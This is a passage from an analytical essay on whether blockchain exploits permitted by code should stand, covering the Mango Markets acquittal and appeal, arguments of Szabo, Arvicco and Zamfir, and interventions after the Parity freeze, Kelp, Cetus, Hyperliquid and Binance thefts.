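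The trial court made this ruling in its own case. Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows a trial judge to set aside a guilty verdict if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence. Some lawyers, including Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025) in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, have mistakenly described the ruling as an appeal. Other judges may find a trial judge's reasoning persuasive but are not bound by it, whereas an appeals court's decision would bind the trial courts below it.

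#### Venue

The US Constitution entitles defendants to a trial in the state and district where the crime took place. Prosecutors had two main links to New York. AscendEX, one of the exchanges on which Eisenberg bought MNGO, used a vendor with staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation. A Mango user in Poughkeepsie, a city within the district, had also tried and failed to withdraw MNGO while the price was manipulated.

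Subramanian held that neither link was enough. Venue depends on where the accused carried out an essential part of the crime. According to Venable's summary, the vendor's staff detected the manipulation but took no part in it, and the Poughkeepsie user's failed withdrawal was a consequence of it. Judges seldom overturn a verdict on this ground, since prosecutors only have to show that their choice of venue is more likely right than wrong. But blockchains make venue harder to establish. Mango had no head office, and neither Eisenberg nor any of the three exchanges was in New York.

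This has little to do with whether the code allowed the trades. If Eisenberg had made the same trades from Manhattan, the venue argument would have failed, and the two commodities convictions would probably have survived the motion.

#### The missing false statement

For wire fraud, prosecutors also had to prove a material misrepresentation, a false statement important enough to affect the victim's decision. Eisenberg had not filled in an application or talked to a lender, so they had to find the statement in his conduct. They argued that borrowing implies an intention to repay, and that offering collateral implies that it is valuable and has not been manipulated.

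Subramanian rejected the first argument because he saw no evidence that Mango required a promise to repay. The platform had no terms of service, and he found no rules about borrowing, no ban on manipulation and no formal duty to repay a loan or keep enough collateral in the account. "There was just the word 'borrow'", he wrote, and he thought the developers could just as well have labelled the function "access collateral".

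He rejected the second argument because the platform had "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", so Eisenberg had not represented anything untrue. This is harder to accept at first, because the judge also found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. "Actual value" must mean the price at which MNGO was trading at that moment. People were buying and selling at that price, although nobody could have turned the position into cash at it. But Mango's contracts only checked the price and did not require borrowers to explain how it had come about, so Eisenberg never made a false statement about it. The reasoning seems sound if wire fraud requires something close to a false statement, but weaker if conduct alone can mislead, as prosecutors maintained.

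### What the ruling settled about "the code allowed it"

Subramanian found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO to get the loans, and he did not hold that the trades were lawful because Mango's code permitted them. WilmerHale notes that prosecutors could charge that manipulation in another district. If the code's permission were a complete defence, the commodities charges would have failed in every district.

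WilmerHale also concludes from the ruling that what a platform's code allows can help decide whether conduct is fraudulent only when the conduct takes place on that platform, where the code shapes what participants expect from each other. People who traded MNGO on AscendEX had not agreed to Mango's lending rules, and many may never have used Mango. Eisenberg's purchases changed the price they paid, and the court judged those purchases by their effect on the wider market.

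The DAO attack involved no such outside market, since the attacker only called functions of The DAO and of contracts connected to it. So WilmerHale's point is a strong answer to "the code allowed it" when an exploit works by moving a price on an outside market, but it doesn't apply when the whole exploit takes place inside one system.

The wire fraud acquittal helps future exploiters, but it depends heavily on Mango not having written down certain rules. A short page of terms requiring borrowers to repay and forbidding them to manipulate collateral might have given prosecutors the false promise they needed. On the strong version of "code is law", such a page should make no difference, because only the code counts. Subramanian looked for rules outside the code and acquitted after finding none. The DAO's terms, by contrast, expressly gave the code priority over every description of it, and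 his opinion doesn't settle how a court should treat such a clause.

It also remains open whether a person can defraud a program by lying to it. Suppose Mango's contracts had required borrowers to tick a box confirming that they had not traded MNGO that day, and Eisenberg had ticked it. His statement would have been false, and a court would have had to decide whether it mattered that no human read it.

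US courts have also recently been narrowing wire fraud in cases without smart contracts. WilmerHale compares the Eisenberg ruling with the case of Mark Johnson, a former head of foreign exchange trading at a large bank. Johnson's desk bought pounds ahead of a client's order for about £2.25 billion. The price peaked at the moment that set what the client would pay, and the bank made about $7 million. Prosecutors said Johnson had implied that the bank would not push up the price. A jury convicted him in 2017, and he served a two-year prison sentence. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, later overturned the conviction after the Supreme Court limited wire fraud to schemes that deprive victims of traditional forms of property.

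Johnson won on a different legal point from Eisenberg, which limits the comparison. Still, it makes it less likely that Eisenberg benefited from special leniency towards code. In both cases prosecutors argued that aggressive trading was fraud because of something the trader had supposedly implied, and in Johnson's case the other party was a company with human advisers.

### The appeal

Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal to the Second Circuit and filed their brief on 22 December 2025. The government usually cannot appeal an acquittal, because nobody may face trial twice for the same offence. It could appeal here because a jury had convicted Eisenberg before Subramanian acquitted him, so the Second Circuit could reverse Subramanian and restore the verdict without a new trial.

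The brief's most concrete argument is that the judge ignored evidence from Mango's user guide. According to DL News, prosecutors say the guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio above 0%" until they repaid the loan. If the guide did impose those duties, it is hard to maintain that Mango had no rules about borrowing or that the word "borrow" came with no further terms.

The guide may help them less than it first seems to, however. On a platform like Mango, interest builds up automatically, and when an account's health ratio falls below zero, the contracts let other users sell off its collateral. A sentence telling borrowers to keep the ratio above zero could therefore express a duty, or it could simply warn them what the software will do if they don't. If it is only a warning, a borrower who lets the ratio fall has not broken a promise, just as a driver who stays in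 a car park after the gates lock has not broken one. The right reading probably depends on the full wording and on what users took it to mean, and a jury that had seen the evidence sided with the government. Under Rule 29, judges are supposed to resolve such doubts in favour of the verdict, so the appeal has a reasonable chance on this point.

Prosecutors also argue that fraud does not require a written contract. They cite earlier cases in which courts upheld the convictions of people who had persuaded others to invest with promises that appeared in no contract. Prosecutors are right about contracts, but those cases differ from Eisenberg's because the defendants had made promises to other people.

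Their last argument is about automation. They compare Mango's contracts to the software banks use to approve loans, and add that people controlled the platform and could change or pause it, as they did after the trades. The comparison shows that automation alone can't be a defence, because otherwise anyone could lie to a bank's website without consequences. But unlike Mango, a bank normally has applicants state an income or describe a property on a form, and a false entry is a misrepresentation whether a person or software reads it. The power to pause the platform is better evidence that Mango's code wasn't final than that Eisenberg deceived anyone, since nobody with that power took part in the decision to lend.

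Even if the Second Circuit accepts all this, prosecutors would not get the wire fraud conviction restored, because Subramanian also found that New York was the wrong venue for that charge. Winning on the false statement would still turn a final acquittal into a procedural failure that prosecutors could try to repair in another district.

### Possible new charges and the civil suits

The two commodities charges are already in that position. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that a trial in the wrong place does not rule out a retrial in the right one. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted on the day of the ruling that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to prosecute again. Puerto Rico would be the obvious place, since Eisenberg traded from there. The ordinary five-year limit for federal charges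 runs out in October 2027. News outlets do not appear to have reported new charges or a decision on the appeal.

Eisenberg is meanwhile in prison for a different crime. After his arrest over the Mango trades, investigators found child sexual abuse material in his possession. He pleaded guilty to possessing it and received a four-year sentence, which the May 2025 ruling did not affect.

Two federal regulators also sued Eisenberg in January 2023. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets, accused him of manipulating the price of the perpetuals. The Securities and Exchange Commission treated MNGO as a security and accused him of manipulating its price. The wire fraud acquittal does not decide these cases or the suit by Mango Labs, because a civil claimant only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, and a manipulation claim can succeed without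 a false statement to Mango.

Other defendants have nonetheless started to use the acquittal. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that a lawyer for one of the Peraire-Bueno brothers cited it to argue that a proposed Ethereum transaction contains no promise about the order in which transactions will run.

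## The case for letting the code stand

Eisenberg had millions of dollars at stake when he defended Mango's code. People who gained nothing from any exploit have made better arguments for letting such outcomes stand. Most of them were reacting to the 2016 fork, and they drew on ideas that Nick Szabo, a computer scientist with an interest in contract law, had published twenty years earlier.

### What Szabo proposed

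Szabo (1996), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as a set of promises in digital form, together with the procedures by which the parties carry them out. He wanted to make breaking a promise expensive, which a good lock does beforehand and a court does after the fact. He called the vending machine the ancestor of the smart contract and said its till should hold less money than it would cost to break into the machine, a condition that later writers tend to drop. The DAO failed this test because it kept $150 million behind a flaw that cost very little to exploit.

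Szabo also argued for privity, the principle in contract law that outsiders have no say in enforcing other people's agreement. But he made an exception for arbitrators the parties had chosen, and he wanted designers to preserve the lessons of centuries of common law. His argument therefore supports keeping uninvited people out of a contract, but gives little support to the view that nobody may ever correct a program.

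### Consent and notice

The argument from consent is that people who join a system accept its published rules, and so accept results they dislike. In the shared-pot example, the other nine owners joined knowing that the code would decide who was paid. The argument assumes that they joined freely, that they took the code to be the whole agreement, and that agreeing to rules means agreeing to consequences nobody foresaw. The last assumption is the hardest to defend when the consequence is an exploit.

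Supporters of Ethereum Classic apply the argument to the blockchain more than to the fund. Ethereum Classic's declaration quotes Ethereum's advertising, which promised that programs would run "exactly as programmed", with no possibility of fraud, censorship or outside interference. Arvicco, the project's pseudonymous coordinator, had helped finance Ethereum by buying ether before its launch. In an interview that Ethereum Classic (2017) published, he recalled expecting Ethereum to stay neutral, open and immutable whatever happened. Holders like him have a more convincing complaint than the attacker does, because they had relied on a promise about the whole network and the fork broke it to help investors in one application. But the promise also ruled out fraud, so someone who regards the exploit as fraud can answer that Ethereum had to allow interference to keep its promise about fraud.

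Nine days before the fork, Arvicco (2016) wrote in *A Crypto-Decentralist Manifesto* that a blockchain's rules may change only if 100% of participants agree. Under that rule, one holdout could block any upgrade. The declaration, written a month later, is more practical and permits forks that update or upgrade the technology. But a community that allows some changes without unanimous consent needs a separate reason to rule out rescues.

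The argument from notice is that everyone could read the rules and work out their consequences before acting, whereas an override changes the result afterwards. This argument does not depend on anyone's consent. It resembles the principle that criminal courts generally may not punish an act that no law prohibited at the time. It assumes that publishing code gives fair warning.

Szabo had doubts about this. He warned of "smart fine print", things software does without one party's knowledge. His example was supermarket payment terminals that never told customers whether the shop was linking their names to their purchases. He thought designers had to convey what a contract does through images that ordinary people can follow. Publishing source code that experienced reviewers misread, as they did with The DAO, falls well short of that. The argument from notice works reasonably well between professional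 traders who employ people to read code, but it is weak against someone who deposited their savings.

### Equal treatment and neutrality

After the fork, Arvicco asked who would be the police, the judge and the jury if a blockchain community decided to deal with thefts, and how anyone could appeal. He thought making a single exception was even worse than setting up a system of justice. Other victims would ask why this theft got special treatment and "whose buddy" they needed to be to get the same, and lawyers would cite the exception to demand reversals for their own clients.

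This argument from equal treatment assumes that people with the power to rescue will favour those they know, and that no procedure would stop them. Conflicts of interest among the backers of the DAO fork give it some support. But refusing every victim is equal treatment only in a narrow sense, since people who can read code will keep taking money from people who can't. Fear of favouritism could also lead to a rescue procedure with published criteria that applies to everyone.

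The argument from neutrality concerns people who live under different governments. Szabo called the costs of trading across many legal systems a "Gordian knot" that smart contracts could cut. The declaration asks who is to say what is right and wrong in a global community where everyone has their own laws, customs and beliefs. Its signatories also argued that if operators can declare one person's ether tainted, one unit is no longer as good as another.

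As a claim about morality, this goes too far. Nearly every legal system prohibits theft, and people on both sides of the DAO dispute thought theft was wrong. They disagreed about whether the exploit was theft and who should respond. The more modest claim that validators are the wrong people to decide holds up better. They have no training as judges, nobody appointed them, and they live in dozens of countries. Arvicco needs only this claim, because he sends victims to the courts. That does little for victims if the thief is anonymous or lives where no court will help them.

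### Szabo's law and Zamfir's objections

By 2019, many blockchain developers took it for granted that they should change a blockchain only for technical maintenance. Vlad Zamfir, an Ethereum researcher who had been a curator of The DAO, named this rule "Szabo's law" in an essay that January, *Against Szabo's Law, For a New Crypto Legal System*. He called it a law because developers cited it to settle disputes. According to FullyCrypto (2019), Szabo later replied that Zamfir had made up views for him, so the name describes developers' practice more reliably than it describes Szabo's beliefs.

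Zamfir's practical argument, which FullyCrypto quotes, is that developers who follow Szabo's law will almost always say they can do nothing when a legal system brings them a dispute over their blockchain. The legal system can then handle the dispute without changing the blockchain, or it can limit the damage by making it illegal to use or develop the blockchain. Arvicco would welcome the first outcome. The second becomes likely only if many serious disputes leave courts with nobody to act against. Prosecutors could charge Eisenberg because he had announced who he was, but they have never put anyone on trial for the DAO exploit, so Zamfir's worry has some basis.

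Defenders of the rule gave two different replies. McCoy, in *Towards a free market for P2P governance*, argued that Szabo's law is an ethos of minimal intervention and that users who dislike it can pick another blockchain. McCoy was building a cryptocurrency with its own voting system and expected blockchains to compete on such policies. Competition helps people who are choosing where to put their money, but not someone whose money is already locked in a faulty contract, because that person cannot move it to a competitor.

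The forum post *Vlad Zamfir's Dilemma* offered the other reply. It conceded that software that runs by itself cannot fully protect people from governments, but argued that partial protection still matters because it gives governments a reason to negotiate rather than simply enforce their rules. On this view, developers who show that they can alter the ledger on request give up their bargaining power. This political argument would apply even if a particular rescue were perfectly fair.

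### The Parity freeze

Parity Technologies, founded by Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, offered wallets that required several people's signatures to spend money. In July 2017 thieves used a flaw in them to steal about 153,000 ether, and Parity released new code the next day. To save space, every new wallet forwarded its instructions to one shared program, the library.

The library had a setup function that made whoever called it an owner. The function did nothing in a wallet that already had owners, but nobody had ever run it on the library itself. On 6 November 2017 a user called devops199 ran it, became the library's owner, and used that power to delete the library. The wallets now forwarded instructions to an empty address, so nobody could move the ether inside them.

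Devops199 claimed this was an accident and made no money from it, so it was not an exploit in the strict sense. But it is a harder test for the position than an exploit would be, because restoring the library would take nothing out of any account and no thief was claiming a right to the money.

The freeze covered 513,774 ether, then worth around $150 million. According to *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol (EFRP)*, a 2025 proposal by some of the victims, the freeze affected 598 wallets. Polkadot, a blockchain project that Parity was developing, had 306,276 ether in them, the investment firm ICONOMI had 114,939, and individuals had 38,944. These victims stress that Parity itself lost no ether. That seems true, although the company had an interest in Polkadot's funding.

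In 2018 Parity employee Afri Schoedon proposed EIP-999, a change to Ethereum that would restore the library with a patch so that nobody could claim or delete it. Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH* reports that a slim majority opposed the proposal in a poll weighted by ether held. The owners of frozen ether, including Polkadot, stood to gain the most and could vote with that ether, but the proposal still lost. Critics complained that people could game the poll by moving coins around.

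In the forum debate, *EIP-999*, opponents mostly gave the reasons Arvicco had given two years earlier. They argued that choosing which losses to repair would invite bribery, and that Parity had a great deal to gain. Many other people had lost ether through mistakes and had waited longer, they said. They also objected that Parity had not paid for an outside audit of code that guarded hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a bailout would reward carelessness. Another participant suggested that people who want reversible transactions should use applications that offer them and leave the underlying blockchain alone.

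Some of these objections pull in opposite directions. An earlier proposal, EIP-867, would have created a general procedure for recoveries, and critics had answered that recoveries should be rare exceptions. EIP-999 asked for one exception, and critics answered that everybody should be able to recover their ether. One participant divided the community into four camps. With invented shares for each camp, it is easy to see how both proposals could fail:

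| Camp | Share (invented) | General procedure (EIP-867) | One repair (EIP-999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery of any kind | 30% | No | No |
| A general procedure only | 25% | Yes | No |
| A single exception only | 25% | No | Yes |
| Either | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | | 45% | 45% |

In this example, 70% of people want some kind of recovery and none takes place. Nobody measured the real shares, but they could have been similar, so two failed proposals don't show that most of the community believed in leaving the code alone.

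Parity dropped the matter soon after the poll, announcing that it had no intention of splitting Ethereum. The threat of a split was credible because one opponent in *EIP-999* had promised to maintain an unrepaired chain, and Ethereum Classic had shown that such a chain could survive. But in March 2019 Parity's co-founder Jutta Steiner was still arguing for recovering the money, in an interview with Fortune (2019).

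Victims have since tried to write proposals that avoid the objections. In the 2025 proposal, they offered to give up the frozen ether permanently in return for gradual compensation from transaction fees that Ethereum now destroys. They said this would need no change to the protocol, which is hard to accept because destroying those fees is one of the protocol's rules. A 2026 proposal, *EIP-XXXX*, would restore any deleted library that meets six technical criteria, if enough of the affected owners consent. The rule could never apply to a new case, because Ethereum no longer allows this kind of deletion, so critics could reasonably call it a more carefully worded EIP-999, even though it names no address and looks like a general rule.

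### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. S&P Global (2025) reports that the alleged culprits were the North Korean hacking group Lazarus and that senior Bybit staff had approved the transfers as signers. The attackers targeted the people and equipment that operated the wallet, so nobody could have found the weakness by reading Ethereum's published rules.

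Some people called for Ethereum to "roll back" the theft. Blockworks' *The Ethereum 'rollback' idea was a joke* says that no serious person in the Ethereum community supported this, and suggests that outsiders may have been trying to sow confusion. A true rollback would have cancelled everyone else's loans and trades since the theft, and the narrower method used in 2016 worked only because the DAO attacker's ether was stuck.

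### Why Ethereum refused

We can learn little about principle from the Bybit case, because practical obstacles were enough to rule out a rollback. Someone who had supported the 2016 fork could consistently have opposed this one.

Parity is the more informative case. The ether has not moved since 2017, everyone can identify its owners, and the repair would change one address. Any upgrade carries some risk, but technical difficulty cannot explain nine years of refusal.

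The victims say they got no rescue because there were too few of them. They write that an intervention would have happened long ago if the freeze had hit 60% of users, and they call this "two-tier justice". The comparison with The DAO fits their explanation, since that fund held about 14% of all ether and the Parity wallets held roughly half a percent. But influence also comes from connections, which don't explain the outcome as well. Parity wrote one of the two main programs that ran Ethereum, and its founder had helped create the network, so Polkadot should have been rescued if rescues depended mainly on connections.

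The most likely explanation combines principle with fear of a split. A committed minority believed in leaving the ledger alone and was willing to keep running the old chain. For everyone else, the losses in 2016 had been large enough to risk dividing the network, but saving 598 wallets was not worth risking another split. If so, the victims are partly right that the code stood because a rescue would have helped too few people. But well-connected people also asked for special treatment and failed to get it, which is the equal treatment that defenders of the code promise.

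### Operators choose what to run

A blockchain follows its rules because thousands of people run software containing those rules, and they can install different software. Defenders of "code is law" often write as if nobody decides anything once a program is running, which is the weakest premise in their case. Arvicco compared the code to gravity, and the manifesto describes the blockchain as a "truth machine". *A trustless society*, a 2024 political critique of blockchains, asks who the legislature is if code is law.

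Ethereum Classic is also a product of such choices. About 0.5% of Ethereum's mining power had joined a pool for the old chain before the fork, according to Bitcoin Magazine. Burns (2025), in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, remembers being there "when we made the choice to defend immutability" and calls it a moral commitment, which implies that they could have chosen otherwise. Zamfir made a similar point about Bitcoin's supporters in 2020, joking that they had done a spectacular job of governing together while imagining that no governance was taking place, The Cryptonomist reports.

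Szabo's law also requires judgment, because maintenance and rescue can look much the same in code. In May 2026, *EIP-8253* (Brouwer, 2026) proposed editing a list of old Ethereum accounts directly, with no transaction from their owners. The edit would change a counter in each account so that the software could skip a check. The Parity repair would also edit the ledger directly and move no ether, but it would give particular people access to a fortune. That is a sensible way to distinguish rescue from maintenance, but somebody has to look at who benefits to apply it.

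Once people know they could act, inaction is also a choice. Supporters of the 2026 Parity proposal asked for "a deliberate yes, or a deliberate no" before a planned clean-up of dormant data closes the question permanently. Weeks later they were still asking for substantive replies. Developers may have good reasons to leave the ether frozen, but they can't claim the decision isn't theirs.

Defenders' best reply is to concede all of this and argue that overrides are hard to carry out. An override on a large blockchain needs developers to write new software and most operators to install it, in public, with the risk that the network splits. Unlike a judge, who has to rule on every case that somebody files, a blockchain community can let nearly every case fail by doing nothing, so bribing a few people achieves little. Legislators can amend a constitution too, but it still protects people because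 amending it is difficult. Defenders who argue this way give up the claim that no human being decides. They keep most of what Arvicco wanted from that claim, but not all of it, because he predicted that interest groups would go after any loophole, and the Parity victims, encouraged by the precedent of 2016, have been lobbying since 2017.

The reply also assumes that operators would notice a bad change and refuse it. For *Defining DLT Immutability*, Lynham and Goodell (2025) surveyed and interviewed operators on Cosmos, a family of blockchains whose participants vote on upgrades. At least half of those surveyed thought blockchains should be immutable. Yet several of the seven interviewees said they rarely or never checked an upgrade's code before installing it, and one said that objecting would make no difference. Another described a vote to take tokens from a holder whose voting power worried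 the others. That operator thought the ledger should be immutable, but accepted that "if the majority decides something, then that's how it goes".

Where operators install whatever updates they receive, an override requires little more than persuading the developers and winning a vote, and a minority has much less protection than the phrase "code is law" implies. We can't infer how Ethereum's operators would behave from seven interviews on blockchains with built-in voting, and the argument over EIP-999 suggests that people there do pay attention when someone proposes a rescue.

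## The case for override by those who run the system

When defenders of "code is law" concede that operators choose what to run, they give their opponents a useful premise. If a blockchain's rules are whatever rules people have agreed to run, those people can agree to change them, and they have no obligation to the program itself when it misfires. Ethereum's developers took roughly this view in 2016 when they turned to the community over the DAO fork, and Buterin's idea of a "social layer" also depends on it.

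Supporters of override by operators also argue that courts are too slow. An exploiter can move money within minutes, while a court usually needs a lawsuit and at least a few weeks. They add that many exploits are obvious failures that people can recognise without a judge. In the shared-pot example, none of the owners thinks the pot was meant to let one program register ten times.

Griff Green, who was one of The DAO's rescuers in 2016 and later joined the security council of the blockchain Arbitrum, has made a moral case for override. After the council took ether from a suspected thief in April 2026, he posted the saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing, and added that "today, we decided to do" something, as index.vn (2026) reports.

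The argument from authority shows that a community as a whole may change its rules, but not that a dozen people may do so overnight on its behalf. The community must have delegated that power to them beforehand, in a way that newcomers can find out about, as some blockchains have done.

### Security councils

Arbitrum One is a blockchain that processes transactions cheaply and relies on contracts on Ethereum for its security. Holders of its token, ARB, form the Arbitrum DAO, which votes on the system's rules and elects a security council of twelve. Any nine of the council's members can replace core contracts without the vote and waiting periods that other changes require.

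Most of the council's work is repair. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes a bug in the software that runs Arbitrum's programs. The Arbitrum Foundation alerted the council at 12:23 p.m. on 13 October 2025, and the repair was complete at 2:30 p.m. A second report with the same title, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes a flaw in a contract in the DAO's voting system, which the council took almost three days to fix in May 2026. Neither flaw put anyone's money at risk.

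Few people object to repairs like these, and even Szabo's law allows technical maintenance. But anyone who can replace the code that controls assets can also move the assets. A council that can fix bugs within two hours can therefore also empty an account, whether or not the voters intended this.

### The Arbitrum freeze of April 2026

The council used this power after the theft from Kelp DAO on 18 April 2026. Kelp issues rsETH, a token backed by ether that earns fees for helping to secure other systems. Kelp used a bridge to move rsETH between blockchains. A bridge releases tokens on one chain when it receives a message that somebody has locked them on another. According to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), the bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm these messages, and the attacker drained 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

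This was theft by stolen access, because the attacker used a forged message to obtain the tokens. The attacker then deposited much of the rsETH as collateral on Aave, a lending market, and borrowed ether against it, which left Aave with about $190 million in bad debt. Some of the attacker's ether was at an address on Arbitrum One.

Arbitrum accepts instructions from Ethereum through a contract called the Inbox, which normally records who sent each one. In *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council reported how it got around this:

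1. Contributors to Arbitrum prepared a transaction on Ethereum, and council members checked and signed it.
2. The transaction replaced the Inbox's code with a version containing one extra function, which let the caller name any address as the sender.
3. The council used that function to send an instruction that appeared to come from the attacker's address, transferring 30,765.67 ether, about $71 million, to a holding address.
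4. The same transaction put the original code back.

All of this happened within a single transaction, so no outsider could have called the extra function. The council didn't need the attacker's private key, and Arbitrum's operators didn't have to install new software because the system they were already running acted on messages from the Inbox. That is a large practical difference from the hard fork of 2016, which needed most of Ethereum's miners to cooperate.

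The council called this a freeze, but it was closer to a seizure because the ether moved to a different address. The Inbox now has its original code again. *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an article from the automated news site Basis Desk, notes that the upgrade is still visible in Ethereum's event log. Programs that work out ownership from signed transactions alone would get the wrong answer.

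Nine of the twelve members voted for the action, according to Coinpedia's *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Nine is the minimum required, and signing usually stops once there are enough signatures, so we can't infer from the count whether the other three disagreed. Arbitrum said in a public statement, quoted in The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, that the council had acted "with input from law enforcement as to the exploiter's identity" and had not affected other users.

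The case is weaker evidence that override is fast than its supporters suggest. The freeze came two or three days after the theft (the council and the press differ on the date), and it worked because the thief had left the ether where it was. It recovered only about a quarter of what Kelp had lost. Still, no court had acted by then, and an ordinary DAO vote would have taken weeks.

### Creditors claim the frozen ether

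The council had left the decision about the ether to Arbitrum's members. In early May, they held a preliminary poll on sending it to DeFi United, a relief fund that Aave, Kelp and others had set up for people who had lost money. The proposal received 182.2 million votes, or 90.96% of those cast, and nearly all the rest abstained. A binding vote still had to follow, in a process that would take about 49 days, according to *Aave Liquidates Kelp Hacker Positions as Arbitrum Vote Clears Path*.

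Before the poll closed, a lawyer posted on Arbitrum DAO's public forum on behalf of people who had won three court judgments against North Korea for killings and other attacks (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). With the permission of a federal court in New York, he served the DAO with a restraining notice that forbade it to transfer the ether. He warned that disobeying the notice would be punishable as contempt of court.

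| Judgment | Year | Compensation and punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | 2015 | $330 million |
| Kaplan | 2016 | $169 million |
| Calderon-Cardona | 2010 | $378 million |
| Total, before interest | | $877 million |

These creditors had no connection with Kelp. According to Unchained's summary, they argued that the company behind the bridge technology had blamed the theft on North Korea's Lazarus Group, and that US law lets victims of state-sponsored terrorism collect from assets tied to the state responsible. If North Korea was the thief, they said, the ether was North Korean property.

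Aave LLC, a company that develops the lending market, asked the court to cancel the notice, arguing that "a thief does not own what he steals" (The Block, *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze*, 2026) and that nobody had proved North Korea was responsible. The first argument seems stronger. If stolen goods could be used to pay the thief's debts, the victims of one crime would be compensating the victims of another.

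Judge Margaret Garnett's order in May let the DAO hold its binding vote and transfer the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, and it protected everyone who took part from a charge of violating the notice. yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* explains that the restraint still applied after the transfer. Aave LLC agreed to obey the notice as though the creditors had served it on the company directly. Garnett reserved every other question, including who was right and whether to grant Aave's demand that the creditors put up a $300 million bond. Who will finally get the ether still seems to be undecided.

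The creditors could make this claim only because of the freeze. The New York statute behind the notice covers a third party who owes the debtor money or has custody of property in which the debtor has an interest. While the ether was at the attacker's address, Arbitrum's members could say they had no such property in their custody. Once the council had moved it to an address the DAO controlled, the creditors had somebody to serve. The voters also had reason to worry, because members of bZx DAO had faced liability. Garnett's order protected them from that risk, but only for this one transfer.

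A body that can move funds will attract people who want it to move them. Some will be creditors and governments with a lawful claim, and others will be thieves. Thieves took control of the Drift administrators' signing authority, and the nine signatures on Arbitrum would be worth far more. Developers who say they can't do anything are partly protecting themselves from these claimants and thieves.

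None of this makes the freeze a mistake. Without it, the thief would have kept $71 million. The worst outcome for Kelp's and Aave's users now is that the money goes to families with judgments against North Korea, which would leave those users no worse off than if the thief had kept it.

### Sui and the Cetus exploit

The exploit of Cetus on 22 May 2025 is a better test of whether operators should undo moves that the code permits than the Kelp theft, which is weak evidence because the code permitted it only in the sense that a lock permits a stolen key. Cetus was the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. One of its programs had a faulty check for numbers too large to handle, and by choosing the right number, the attacker could deposit a single unit of a token and get credit for an enormous deposit. The attacker then withdrew about $220 million of other people's assets against that credit.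 Anyone could have found the flaw in the published code.

The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Within hours, Sui's validators froze most of the rest by refusing every transaction from the attacker's addresses, which avoided the flaw in Ethereum's failed soft fork of 2016. About $162 million remained at those addresses, where the attacker could not move it.

The validators then voted on whether to take the money back. By 29 May, validators representing 90.9% of the stake (the coins pledged to them, which determine their voting weight) had approved. A change to Sui's software let two transactions move the assets, without the attacker's signature, to a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm controlled jointly. Cetus said that, with a loan from the foundation, it could cover the remaining losses too.

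This is the clearest recent case of operators overriding a permitted move, and the argument from plain failure applies well here. Nobody could sincerely believe that one unit of a token was meant to buy a claim worth millions. The vote is also more impressive than the DAO fork's, because nearly all the voting weight took part and the result wasn't close. But the validators had already frozen the funds when they voted. Voting no would have meant releasing $162 million to a thief, and it is hard to imagine them choosing that.

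### Hyperliquid and the JELLY market

Two months earlier, the operators of Hyperliquid, a futures exchange that runs on its own blockchain, had intervened on much more doubtful grounds. Users can deposit money in the exchange's vault for a share of the profits, and the vault takes over the positions of traders who run out of collateral.

On 26 March 2025 a trader opened a short position of about $4 million in JELLY, a thinly traded token, and took the opposite side through other accounts. The trader then withdrew collateral from the short account, and buyers on other markets bid the price of JELLY up more than fourfold. The vault took over the losing short position and soon had a paper loss of around $12 million. As on Mango Markets, the weakness was that someone could push up the price.

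Hyperliquid's validators voted to close the market. They settled every position at $0.0095, roughly the price the trader had opened the short at, although JELLY was by then trading at about five times that. The vault ended the day with a profit of about $700,000. Hyperliquid's foundation promised to compensate users who had lost money on the settlement, except those with addresses it had flagged as suspicious.

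There is a reasonable argument for the price the validators chose, since it was close to the last unmanipulated price. But the validators had an interest in the exchange and its vault, and insiders decided that manipulation had taken place, what the fair price was and who deserved compensation. The failure was also less clear than on Sui. Ordinary traders open short positions, withdraw collateral and buy tokens elsewhere, and only the combination and the motive made these actions objectionable. Hyperliquid later moved votes on closing markets onto its blockchain, where anyone can count them. This is an improvement, but it does not address the conflict of interest.

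### The Binance theft

The largest intervention so far followed the theft of about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reports Binance's early view that the attackers may have used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit withdrawals. If so, this was another case of stolen access. Binance said the next day that just under half of the money had been frozen.

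Tether and Circle did most of the freezing. Each company can block any address that holds its dollar tokens. Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). No vote took place, and neither company answers to the users of the blockchains on which its tokens circulate. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

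Arbitrum's council used its sender override a second time, about four hours after the theft, and took 8,425 ether and 74.56 million ARB. At early November prices, this was worth about $31 million, or half a percent of what Binance had lost. The council acted much faster than in April, presumably because it already had the method.

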